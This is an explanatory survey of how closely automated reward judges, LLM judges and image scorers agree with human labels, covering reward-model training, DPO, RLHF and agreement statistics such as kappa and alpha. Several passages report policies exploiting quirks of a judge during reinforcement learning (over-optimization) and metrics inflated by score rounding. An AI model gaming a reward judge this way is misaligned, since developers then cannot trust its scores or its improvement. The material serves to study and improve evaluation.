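# How closely automated reward judges agree with the human labels they replace

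## Human labels and the automated judges that stand in for them

An automated judge is a model that scores another AI system's output in place of a human rater. Developers use these scores to decide which of two chatbots is better, which examples to train on, and how to adjust a model during training. The human label that the judge replaces is a rating, a choice between two answers, or a yes/no verdict. Human labels are slow to collect and expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent.

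Automated judges come in a few forms. Developers train a reward model on human labels so that it gives any answer a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions to rate an answer or compare two. An image scorer gives a generated picture a number, usually for how well it fits the prompt. These categories overlap, since some image scorers are reward models for pictures. All of them are useful as substitutes for human labels only to the extent that their scores match the labels people would have given.

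### From one choice to a reward model

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat couplets about a fish whose heart holds an ocean. The other wrote about a fish whose three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Which poem is better is a matter of judgment, so somebody has to choose. If a rater picks the memory poem, the dataset gains one record containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

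That record leaves out much of the raters' judgment. Raters often use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or an eight-point scale that rules out ties, but developers usually keep only which answer was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gain had shrunk. "Chosen" also means only "better than the other one", so one of two answers to a factual question can be recorded as the winner even when both are wrong.

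To turn many such records into a scoring model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, r. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

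Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the records. Suppose the couplet poem scores 0.5 and the memory poem 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the memory poem 73 times out of 100. If the rater did choose it, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater chose the couplets, the loss is 1.31 and an update about 2.7 times as strong narrows the gap. If a hundred raters split 73 to 27 on this pair, the updates would balance at a gap of almost exactly 1. A small gap can therefore mean that raters disagree, rather than that the model has failed to learn.

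Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the formula's result. Since the two answers in a training pair share a prompt, the loss doesn't determine whether a score of 1.5 for a goldfish poem means the same as 1.5 for an answer about taxes.

The reward model is one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning that takes its objective from people's feedback instead of from a reward function that an engineer wrote. The survey lists several benefits of a separate reward model, including that developers can evaluate it on its own. Otherwise, they could detect a bad reward model only from the behavior of the model it had helped to train.

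### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, not training on human labels for the task. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for comparisons from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It contains the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and a list of criteria that includes helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The judge has to write a short explanation, then give a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, because both sway language models, but the instruction does not guarantee that the judge will ignore them.

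When a judge rates a single answer, its prompt contains that answer and a scale. *MINOS* (2025) presents a judge for both generated images and text about images. Its image-generation prompt tells the judge to stick strictly to a stated criterion and to write a brief analysis, followed on a new line by a rating from 1 to 5. A variant now common in training replaces the general criterion with a rubric, which is a checklist specific to the request being answered. In Lambert's example, the request is for five obscure museum artifacts, and the first item on the checklist is whether the answer names exactly five.

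Older setups skipped the explanation. They ended the prompt just before the verdict and compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next word. These probabilities show how strongly the model prefers one option, while a written verdict gives only the winner.

### Scoring pictures

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed CLIPScore, the oldest of the common image scorers, to rate a caption for a photograph without comparing it to captions that people had written. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers in the version they used. Training pulls the embeddings of true image-caption pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine of the angle between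 the two embeddings. The cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 only stretches them to fill the range from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. Developers of image generators use the same score to judge how well an image matches a given text.

A weakness of CLIPScore is that its text embedding can behave like a bag of words. For example, CLIP tends to confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*).

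Other groups started from a model like CLIP and tuned it on people's choices between generated pictures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) describes the main scorers built this way. The Human Preference Score (HPS, with a later version HPSv2) is CLIP tuned on human comparisons, PickScore also learns from pairwise choices, and ImageReward adds a scoring layer trained on human rankings. These are effectively reward models, since they learn what people like in a picture, which includes more than whether it fits the prompt. The tuning does not seem to fix the problem with word order. Lin and colleagues ran these scorers on Winoground, a test in which a scorer must match two pictures to two captions made of the same words. ImageReward got 12.8% of the items fully right, PickScore 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for the untuned CLIPScore, 16.7% for guessing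 and 85.5% for people. Winoground uses photographs, so the test is a little unfair to scorers tuned on generated pictures, but the gap to people is very large.

Another approach is to ask questions about the picture. For TIFA, a language model breaks the prompt into questions, so "parent pointing at child" becomes "who is pointing at the child?" and "who is being pointed at?". A visual question-answering model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. The splitting can fail when a prompt is complex. For a sentence about one person happily on the phone while another sits angrily, a related method produced the question "is the someone happy?". Lin and colleagues instead proposed VQAScore, which puts the entire prompt into a single question, "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". *DEPICT*,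 a question-answering scorer from October 2026, still includes VQAScore's prompt as one term in its score.

### What developers do with the score

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while model preferences have little noise but a lot of bias. How much either kind of error matters depends on how the preferences are used.

Ranking models is the use that requires the least accuracy from an automated judge. A developer compares the average score of many answers from each model, so random errors on single answers largely cancel. A bias toward one model's habits, such as writing long answers, does not cancel. If this bias produces a wrong ranking, scoring more answers only makes that ranking look more certain.

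Filtering means scoring a pool of possible training examples and keeping the best. A scoring error matters only if it moves an example across the cutoff, and when data is plentiful, wrongly discarding a good example does little harm. A less obvious problem is whether to apply the cutoff within each prompt or across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the top answer for every prompt leaves every prompt in the data, while keeping the five highest scores overall takes two answers from one prompt and none from another. The overall cutoff compares scores across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason to trust those comparisons.

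In best-of-n, the system draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. The judge's accuracy matters most at the very top of its range, because an answer can win by being good or by being overrated, and a larger n gives overrated answers more chances to appear. The judge must also be able to distinguish between good answers. Kasaei and colleagues found that image scorers based on question answering often give scores near their maximum of 1, which makes the strongest candidates hard to rank.

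The remaining uses change the model, which researchers then call the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β sets how tightly training holds the policy to that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the change in the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the score. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for such training now take their verdicts from a strong language model. If the judge gets a pair backwards, the update pushes the policy the wrong way. Standard DPO also gives every pair the same weight, so a coin-flip between two equally good poems counts as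 much as a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. At least the damage has a limit, in the usual setup: the pairs are fixed before training starts, and the policy cannot go looking for new mistakes in the judge.

Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely, often over thousands or millions of batches. A penalty for drifting from the starting model slows the process. DPOK uses the same loop to tune an image generator for a higher ImageReward score. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones used to check the judge against people, and training reinforces any quirk that earns a high score. Past some point, the score can keep rising while people like the results less, which researchers call over-optimization. A judge that is good enough to rank finished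 models may therefore be a poor choice for training.

### One object, two research communities

Long before RLHF became popular for language models, translation and summarization researchers were building automatic scores, which they called evaluation metrics, and checking them against human ratings. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that metrics and reward models are the same kind of object, a model that scores the quality of generated content, and that the people who build one rarely read the other group's work.

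The main evidence is a count of citations. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per year from 2021 to 2025 in each of two fields, metrics and reward models, and sorted the works they cite by words in the title or abstract, such as "metric" for the first field and "reward" or "policy" for the second. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Reward-model papers cited their own field almost 40% of the time, and metrics papers cited theirs 15–20% of the time. Keyword sorting is crude, and Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures, but samples of 100 or 200 papers gave similar results. Gehrmann also searched for papers on LLM judges but found only 76 over three years, too few to conclude much.

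Before InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential 2022 paper on RLHF, researchers had trained translation and summarization systems on metrics that counted overlapping words, and the systems had learned to write clumsy text that scored well. InstructGPT cites none of that work and, according to Gehrmann, does not evaluate its reward model.

Two small experiments test whether work in either field is useful in the other. One ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric, on the hard half of a reward-model benchmark for translation, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. CometKiwi has 550 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked correctly 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B, the two best models in the original test. Into German, it was about level with the better of the two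 (68% against 69%). It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations from Chinese into English, with 59% against 77%. CometKiwi is therefore worth including as a baseline, which nobody had done, but it can't generally replace these models.

In the other experiment, language models judged whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using the same instructions as human raters. Their correlation with the human verdicts was between 0.42 and 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. A dedicated metric reached 0.59, but it was trained on labels from the same dataset and may have learned those raters' habits as well as the task. The human raters agreed with one another on 73% of the summaries. Two of the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89%, even though neither correlated above 0.50 with the human verdicts, so agreement between automated judges is poor evidence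 that they agree with people.

Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and tests but keep their models separate because, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a developer trains a model on a score and then reports the same score as the result, readers can't tell from a higher score whether the answers improved or the model only got better at exploiting the judge.

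## What each measure of agreement counts

Gehrmann's two experiments measured agreement differently. CometKiwi's 68% on German translations was the share of choices it got right, while the language models' 0.42 to 0.50 on summaries was a correlation. These figures can't be compared directly, because guessing would score 50% on the first measure and 0 on the second. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, 68% becomes 0.36.

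Studies of automated judges mostly report one or more of eight measures.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | P_o = matching labels / n | How often do the judge and the person give the same label? |
| Pairwise accuracy | C / (C + D) | How often does the judge prefer the answer the person preferred? |
| Cohen's kappa | (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) | How much of the agreement available beyond chance did the judge reach? |
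| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement | How far below chance is the disagreement, for any number of raters? |
| Pearson's r | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²] | How close do the two sets of scores come to a straight line? |
| Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r computed on ranks | Do high ranks from the judge go with high ranks from the person? |
| Kendall's τ | (C − D) / (C + D), without ties | How far do pairs in the same order outnumber pairs in opposite orders? |
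| Mean absolute error | Σ abs(x − y) / n | How many points off is the judge on average? |

Here n is the number of items, x is the judge's score, y is the person's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of those scores. C is the number of pairs of answers that the judge and the person put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. P_e is the agreement expected by chance.

### Converting one measure into another

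If there are no ties, every pair belongs to either C or D. Write a for the pairwise accuracy. Then the share of pairs in opposite orders is 1 − a, and

τ = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 68% and a τ of 0.36 are therefore one result, although 68% sounds decent and 0.36 sounds weak.

For kappa, P_e is the sum over all labels of the share of items the judge gave that label multiplied by the share the person gave it. With two equally common labels, P_e is 0.5 and kappa becomes 2P_o − 1, the same conversion as for τ. Delgado and Tibau (2019) prove in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* that kappa equals Pearson's r between yes/no labels when false alarms and misses are equally common. So if that condition holds and half the verdicts are "yes", a correlation of 0.50 means 75% agreement.

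Krippendorff's alpha compares the labels that different raters gave to the same item and weights each disagreement by how far apart the labels are. It divides the average disagreement by the average expected if labels were drawn at random from the whole pool, then subtracts the result from 1. It works with several raters, missing labels and ordered scales. With two raters and unordered labels, it is very close to kappa, but it pools the two raters' label frequencies, while kappa keeps them separate.

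The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations can disagree. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) plots two examples. Scores that follow a straight line with a lot of noise have a high Pearson correlation and a lower Kendall, while scores in perfect order along a curve have a high Kendall and a lower Pearson. Spearman falls between them. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one point far from the rest of the noisy data raised it to 0.99, while Kendall was 0.82.

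### Right order, wrong level

Correlations do not change if the judge lowers every score by one point. Suppose people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three correlations are 1, but the mean absolute error is one point, raw agreement is zero and kappa is −0.23. The judge would still pick the same best answer as people, but if it were used to keep every answer rated 4 or higher, it would keep one where people would keep two.

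*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests judges on both correlation and kappa. The researchers had 54 language models grade 1,994 answers from question-answering systems against reference answers, and three expert raters graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. If a judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, the researchers then computed its kappa with each expert. They justify the second step with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 too low throughout and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

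The logic is sound, but none of the 54 real judges matches the imaginary case. All 36 that passed the correlation test had a kappa of at least 0.709, compared with an average of 0.801 between pairs of experts. The closest example is lower in the table, where Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B both have a correlation of 0.67 but have kappas of 0.53 and 0.62. Correlation alone would have misled a developer only slightly on this task, perhaps because a three-step scale leaves little room for a constant offset.

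Some judges do have a large offset. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small models with human ratings, and both scored answers too high on average. LLaMA-3-8B was 23.0 points too high, with a mean absolute error of 27.7, which implies that overscoring made up about 92% of its total error. Qwen2.5-7B was 9.5 points too high, with a mean absolute error of 18.6. Subtracting a constant from each model's scores would remove much of this error, but it would not change the order of the answers, which also matched the human ratings poorly, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.34.

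The same ratings can look good or bad depending on the measure. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), people and five language models rated 70 machine-written summaries of survey comments on a scale from 1 to 3 for how well each summary's parts fitted together. Claude 2.1 gave the same rating as the human raters 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41 and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Its alpha was 0.42 when the three possible ratings were treated as unrelated categories and 0.60 when they were treated as ordered. Across all five models, agreement ranged from 76% to 79%, kappa from 0.34 to 0.44 and Spearman correlation from 0.50 to 0.63.

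Turning the kappa formula around explains most of the spread:

P_e = (P_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.79 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.64

Two raters who assigned grades at random, in the same proportions, would have matched on 64% of the ratings, so one grade must have been very common. The higher alpha on the ordered scale suggests that most disagreements were between neighboring grades.

### Ties

A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, because its scores have many decimal places, but an LLM judge with a five-point scale often does. On English-to-German translations, Deutsch and colleagues found that one trained metric tied on 0.7% of pairs and a GPT-4 judge tied on 70%. The experts' scores tied on 53% of pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors.

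The simple formula for τ has no place for these pairs. The common variant τ_b shrinks the result according to how many ties each side has:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)]

T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_m the number tied only in the judge's. τ_b still gives the judge no credit for a tie that people also saw. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one pair out of fifteen wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six pairs wrong, because it scores translations differently that people scored the same. Their τ_b values are almost identical, 0.78 and 0.77. Under three older variants from the annual translation-metrics contest, the second judge gets a perfect 1.0.

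Their remedy is to count a shared tie as a correct answer. With T_hm for the pairs that tie on both sides,

accuracy with ties = (C + T_hm) / (all pairs)

which gives 93% and 60%. The conversion to a τ-like scale, 2a − 1, still works. A judge with finely graded scores would now lose every pair that people tied, so they add a procedure that chooses how small a gap in its scores should count as a tie.

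Ties also make cheating possible. If a judge gives every translation of a sentence the same score, τ_b is undefined for that sentence, which in practice is left out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, the hard sentences dropped out and the average correlation rose substantially.

### When the label that matters is rare

Safety checks are meant to catch unsafe answers, which are rare. Suppose people label 5 of 100 answers unsafe, and the judge also flags 5, but only 2 of those are ones that people labeled unsafe.

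| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 2 | 3 |
| Judge: safe | 3 | 92 |

Raw agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A judge that called every answer safe would have higher raw agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the problem more directly. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, here 40%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes, here 97%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by the average of the two, which is 68% for this judge and 50% for the judge that never flags anything.

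Their argument starts from what developers often want, which is to compare how frequently two models misbehave. If the true rate is x, the judge will report

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

so a true difference between two models shrinks by the factor sensitivity + specificity − 1. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with that factor, and it doesn't depend on how common violations are in the test set.

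Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two judges on 1,000 examples, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, and their counts also give it a higher kappa, 0.42 to 0.38. A has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. The paper overstates the case when it calls A the correct choice. A developer who needs the violation rate itself would get a much closer estimate from B, which reports 11.6%, than from A, which reports 19.6%. A's rate is also noisier, which cancels nearly all of its advantage in detecting a difference between models. Pearson's r, which takes that noise into account, is 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B. Still, in a simulation with randomly generated judges, balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw agreement.

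An automated judge can agree with people on most items and still fail at its task, as a study of grammar tests shows. These tests use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. Native speakers sometimes reject the intended answer, so test authors pay people to check the pairs. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined whether language models could do the checking. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people. The check is meant to find pairs like the 19 in which no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence.

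Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, chose whether to approve or reject each pair, as the human raters had. They matched the majority of held-out raters on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 86.9% for one person and 93.4% for a panel of five. A program that approved every pair would match the majority on about 94.5%. The models rejected only 9% to 20% of the pairs that people rejected, while one person rejected 47%.

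Only 16% of the single person's flags were right, however, compared with 21% to 36% of the models' flags. On F1, which combines the share caught with the share of flags that are right, the person scored 0.24 and the models 0.15 to 0.22. That difference is far from certain because there were only 19 pairs to find. In a set of 1,693 Quebec French pairs, the models caught 38% to 46% of the 112 rejected pairs and one person caught 50%, but the models' F1 was slightly higher. The English result is therefore better evidence that agreement figures can mislead than evidence of how well these models perform in general.

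More worryingly, the judge tends to flag good pairs that other language models get wrong. Tang and Qu also had the judge models rate each sentence separately, and chose Gemini's ratings in advance as their main filter. On the grammar tests, ten open language models were 18.9 points less accurate on the human-supported pairs that this filter flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised their scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random changed nothing. A repetition in Dutch found an accuracy gap of 13.4 points. None of the eight measures would reveal this pattern, because they count errors without recording which items they fall on.

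### The dispute over kappa

Kappa is usually criticized for changing with label frequencies even when raw agreement stays the same. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives tables in which two raters agree on 85 of 100 items. When "yes" and "no" are about equally common, kappa is 0.70. When both raters say "yes" to 80 items and "no" to 5, kappa is 0.32. In another table they agree on 90 items, all of them "yes", and kappa is −0.05.

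Kappa can also be higher when raters differ more in how often they say "yes". With agreement fixed at 60%, kappa is 0.13 when the raters say "yes" to 60 and 70 of 100 items, and 0.26 when they say it to 60 and 30. Delgado and Tibau show that, even with the correct labels held fixed, a worse classifier can get a higher kappa than a better one.

Studies of automated judges repeatedly report low kappas alongside high agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas near or below zero for several judges of rare violations by coding agents, and attributes most of the negative ones to label frequencies. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports two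 substitutes. PABAK is 2P_o − 1, which is kappa with the labels assumed to be equally common. Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's form but sets P_e to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" labels. P_e shrinks as a label gets rarer, so AC1 stays high when agreement is high.

The substitutes have a serious flaw of their own, which the example of 100 answers makes plain.

| Judge | Raw agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
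|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5, right on 2 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 68% |
| Flags nothing | 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 50% |

PABAK and AC1 avoid the paradox by giving full credit for the easy label, so both rank the useless judge first. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, Vach and Gerke argue that AC1 can't simply replace kappa because it compares raw agreement with a conceptually different baseline. Skewed labels have led researchers to opposite decisions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis, used kappa instead of F1 because most labels were expected to be negative. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports kappa, alpha and raw agreement together.

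When a label is rare, then, a low kappa usually means that the judge misses most of what it should catch. But the figure is unstable. If the judge in the example had been right on 3 of its 5 flags, kappa would be 0.58, and if it had been right on only 1, kappa would be 0.16. Five unsafe answers are too few to measure the judge's agreement reliably, whichever formula a researcher uses.

The words researchers use to describe kappa values are less reliable than the values themselves. The usual scale, from Landis and Koch, calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that these cutoffs were arbitrary but thought the scale was a useful guide, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Bedemariam and colleagues use a stricter convention for Krippendorff's alpha and count anything below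 0.67 as low. A value of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" for kappa but "low" for alpha, even though the two coefficients are often nearly equal. The kappa labels also don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, agreement on the same set of psychiatric diagnoses was "moderate" by kappa, at 0.565, and "substantial" by AC1, at 0.757.

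### A test of "kappa deflation"

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa for LLM judges. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chat answers, which experts had marked as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 items with an objectively correct choice, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may understate how well those models can judge.

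The paper's main finding is "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench, every judge's exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. The paper concludes that a judge advertised as 85% accurate on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to exact match not correcting for chance agreement.

It could hardly have turned out otherwise. On any one set of items,

P_o − κ = P_e(1 − P_o) / (1 − P_e)

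which is above zero for every judge that makes a mistake, as long as some agreement by chance is possible. With two equally common labels the gap is simply the judge's error rate. Norman and colleagues grant that the effect follows from Cohen's formula, and present its measurement at scale as the contribution.

The gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 is too large for balanced labels. With two balanced labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The paper's explanation assumes three balanced labels and a chance level of one third, which gives 0.78. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.48 requires raw agreement of about 65%.

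The cause is how ties are treated. Exact match in this study leaves out every comparison that people labeled a tie, while kappa evidently keeps them. Suppose people call 20 of 100 comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B, and the judge never calls a tie. If the judge is right on 68 of the other 80, exact match is 85%. Over all 100 comparisons, agreement is only 0.68 and chance agreement is 0.40, so kappa is 0.47. Alpha would be slightly lower, at 0.45, because the judge and the people use the labels in different proportions. The real results have the same pattern. Kimi K2.5, for example, had an exact match of 84.6%, a kappa of 0.461 and an alpha of 0.446.

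We can use the judges' average scores to split the gap roughly into two parts. If we assume two equally common labels, correcting for chance agreement explains a gap equal to the error rate, and the rest must come from something else.

| Benchmark | Exact match | Kappa | Gap, in points | From chance correction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 0.444 | 38.6 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
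| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 0.554 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 0.810 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

More than half of the gap remains on MT-Bench, where people could call a tie, but almost none remains on the other two benchmarks. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, though Norman and colleagues write that they raise it, and three balanced labels produce less of it than two. On MT-Bench, they mostly found that the judges and the experts disagree about when two answers are equally good. That disagreement is real, but little is often lost when a judge picks one of two answers that people like equally.

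RewardBench illustrates how kappa depends on the way the correct labels are distributed. The standard loading script puts every chosen answer in position A, so the correct label is always "A". Observed and chance agreement are then both equal to the share of items on which the judge says "A", and kappa is exactly 0 for every judge, however accurate. When the positions were shuffled, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

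The study's other results don't depend on the deflation argument. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks when ranked by kappa. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, since the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and by a rough calculation about ten verdicts out of 2,391 separate one judge from the next. Llama's fall is too large to be noise. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.283, against 0.875 for the best judge, so its agreement with experts' preferences in chat answers was a poor guide to whether it could identify a correct answer.

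Norman and colleagues also measured whether judges agree with themselves by running each comparison several times and in both orders. Since every answer appears once in each position, a judge that ignores position should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs, yet it chose the same position in about 69% of its verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 62%. Swapping the two answers changed 19% of Qwen's verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. High repeatability is therefore not evidence that a judge agrees with people, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also give the same verdicts on every run.

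## How far judges of text agree with people

LLM judges became popular largely because of one 2023 result. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and expert raters choose between chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, so the 85% excludes those comparisons.

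By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did. This still roughly holds for chat answers, where the 21 newer judges that Norman and colleagues tested averaged 83% agreement with ties excluded. It doesn't reliably predict how often judges agree with people on other kinds of text.

### JUDGE-BENCH

The broadest test is *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024). They gathered 20 datasets in which people had already judged pieces of text, over 70,000 items in all, and had 11 language models repeat the judgments. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to the JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used.

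The researchers gave the models the raters' original instructions where these were still available, and told the models to answer with only a label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for scales. If a model gave no usable answer, they substituted a random one.

GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 and an average correlation of 0.50. Scores varied very widely around these averages. The table shows the range on some of the datasets for the six models that most reliably gave usable answers.

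| Dataset | What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Six models | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which answer follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same, with bad answers written to fool a judge | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 | – |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is true to its article | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |
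| Topical Chat | Qualities of a chat reply (yes/no) | Kappa | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 | 0.27 |
| ROSCOE-GSM8K | Quality of reasoning on school mathematics | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 | – |
| Recipe-generation | Quality of a machine-written recipe | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Persona Chat | Qualities of a chat reply (scale) | Spearman | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0.61 |
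| WMT 2020 | English-to-German translation | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.81 |
| WMT 2023 | English-to-German translation | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.23 | – |

The negative scores on safety arise partly because the DICES raters could answer "unsure", and the models tended to answer "unsure" or "unsafe" rather than "safe". On another dataset, about medical questions, GPT-4o gave a usable answer only 35% of the time. But Llama-3.1-70B gave one 96% of the time and its kappa was still −0.03, so refusals can't fully explain the negative scores.

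Agreement can vary widely even within a single task. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English-to-German translation was 0.63 on the 2020 data and 0.22 on the 2023 data. Professional translators rated the 2020 set on a scale from 0 to 6, while professional and semi-professional raters scored the 2023 set on a slider from 0 to 100. The later translations may also have been closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank.

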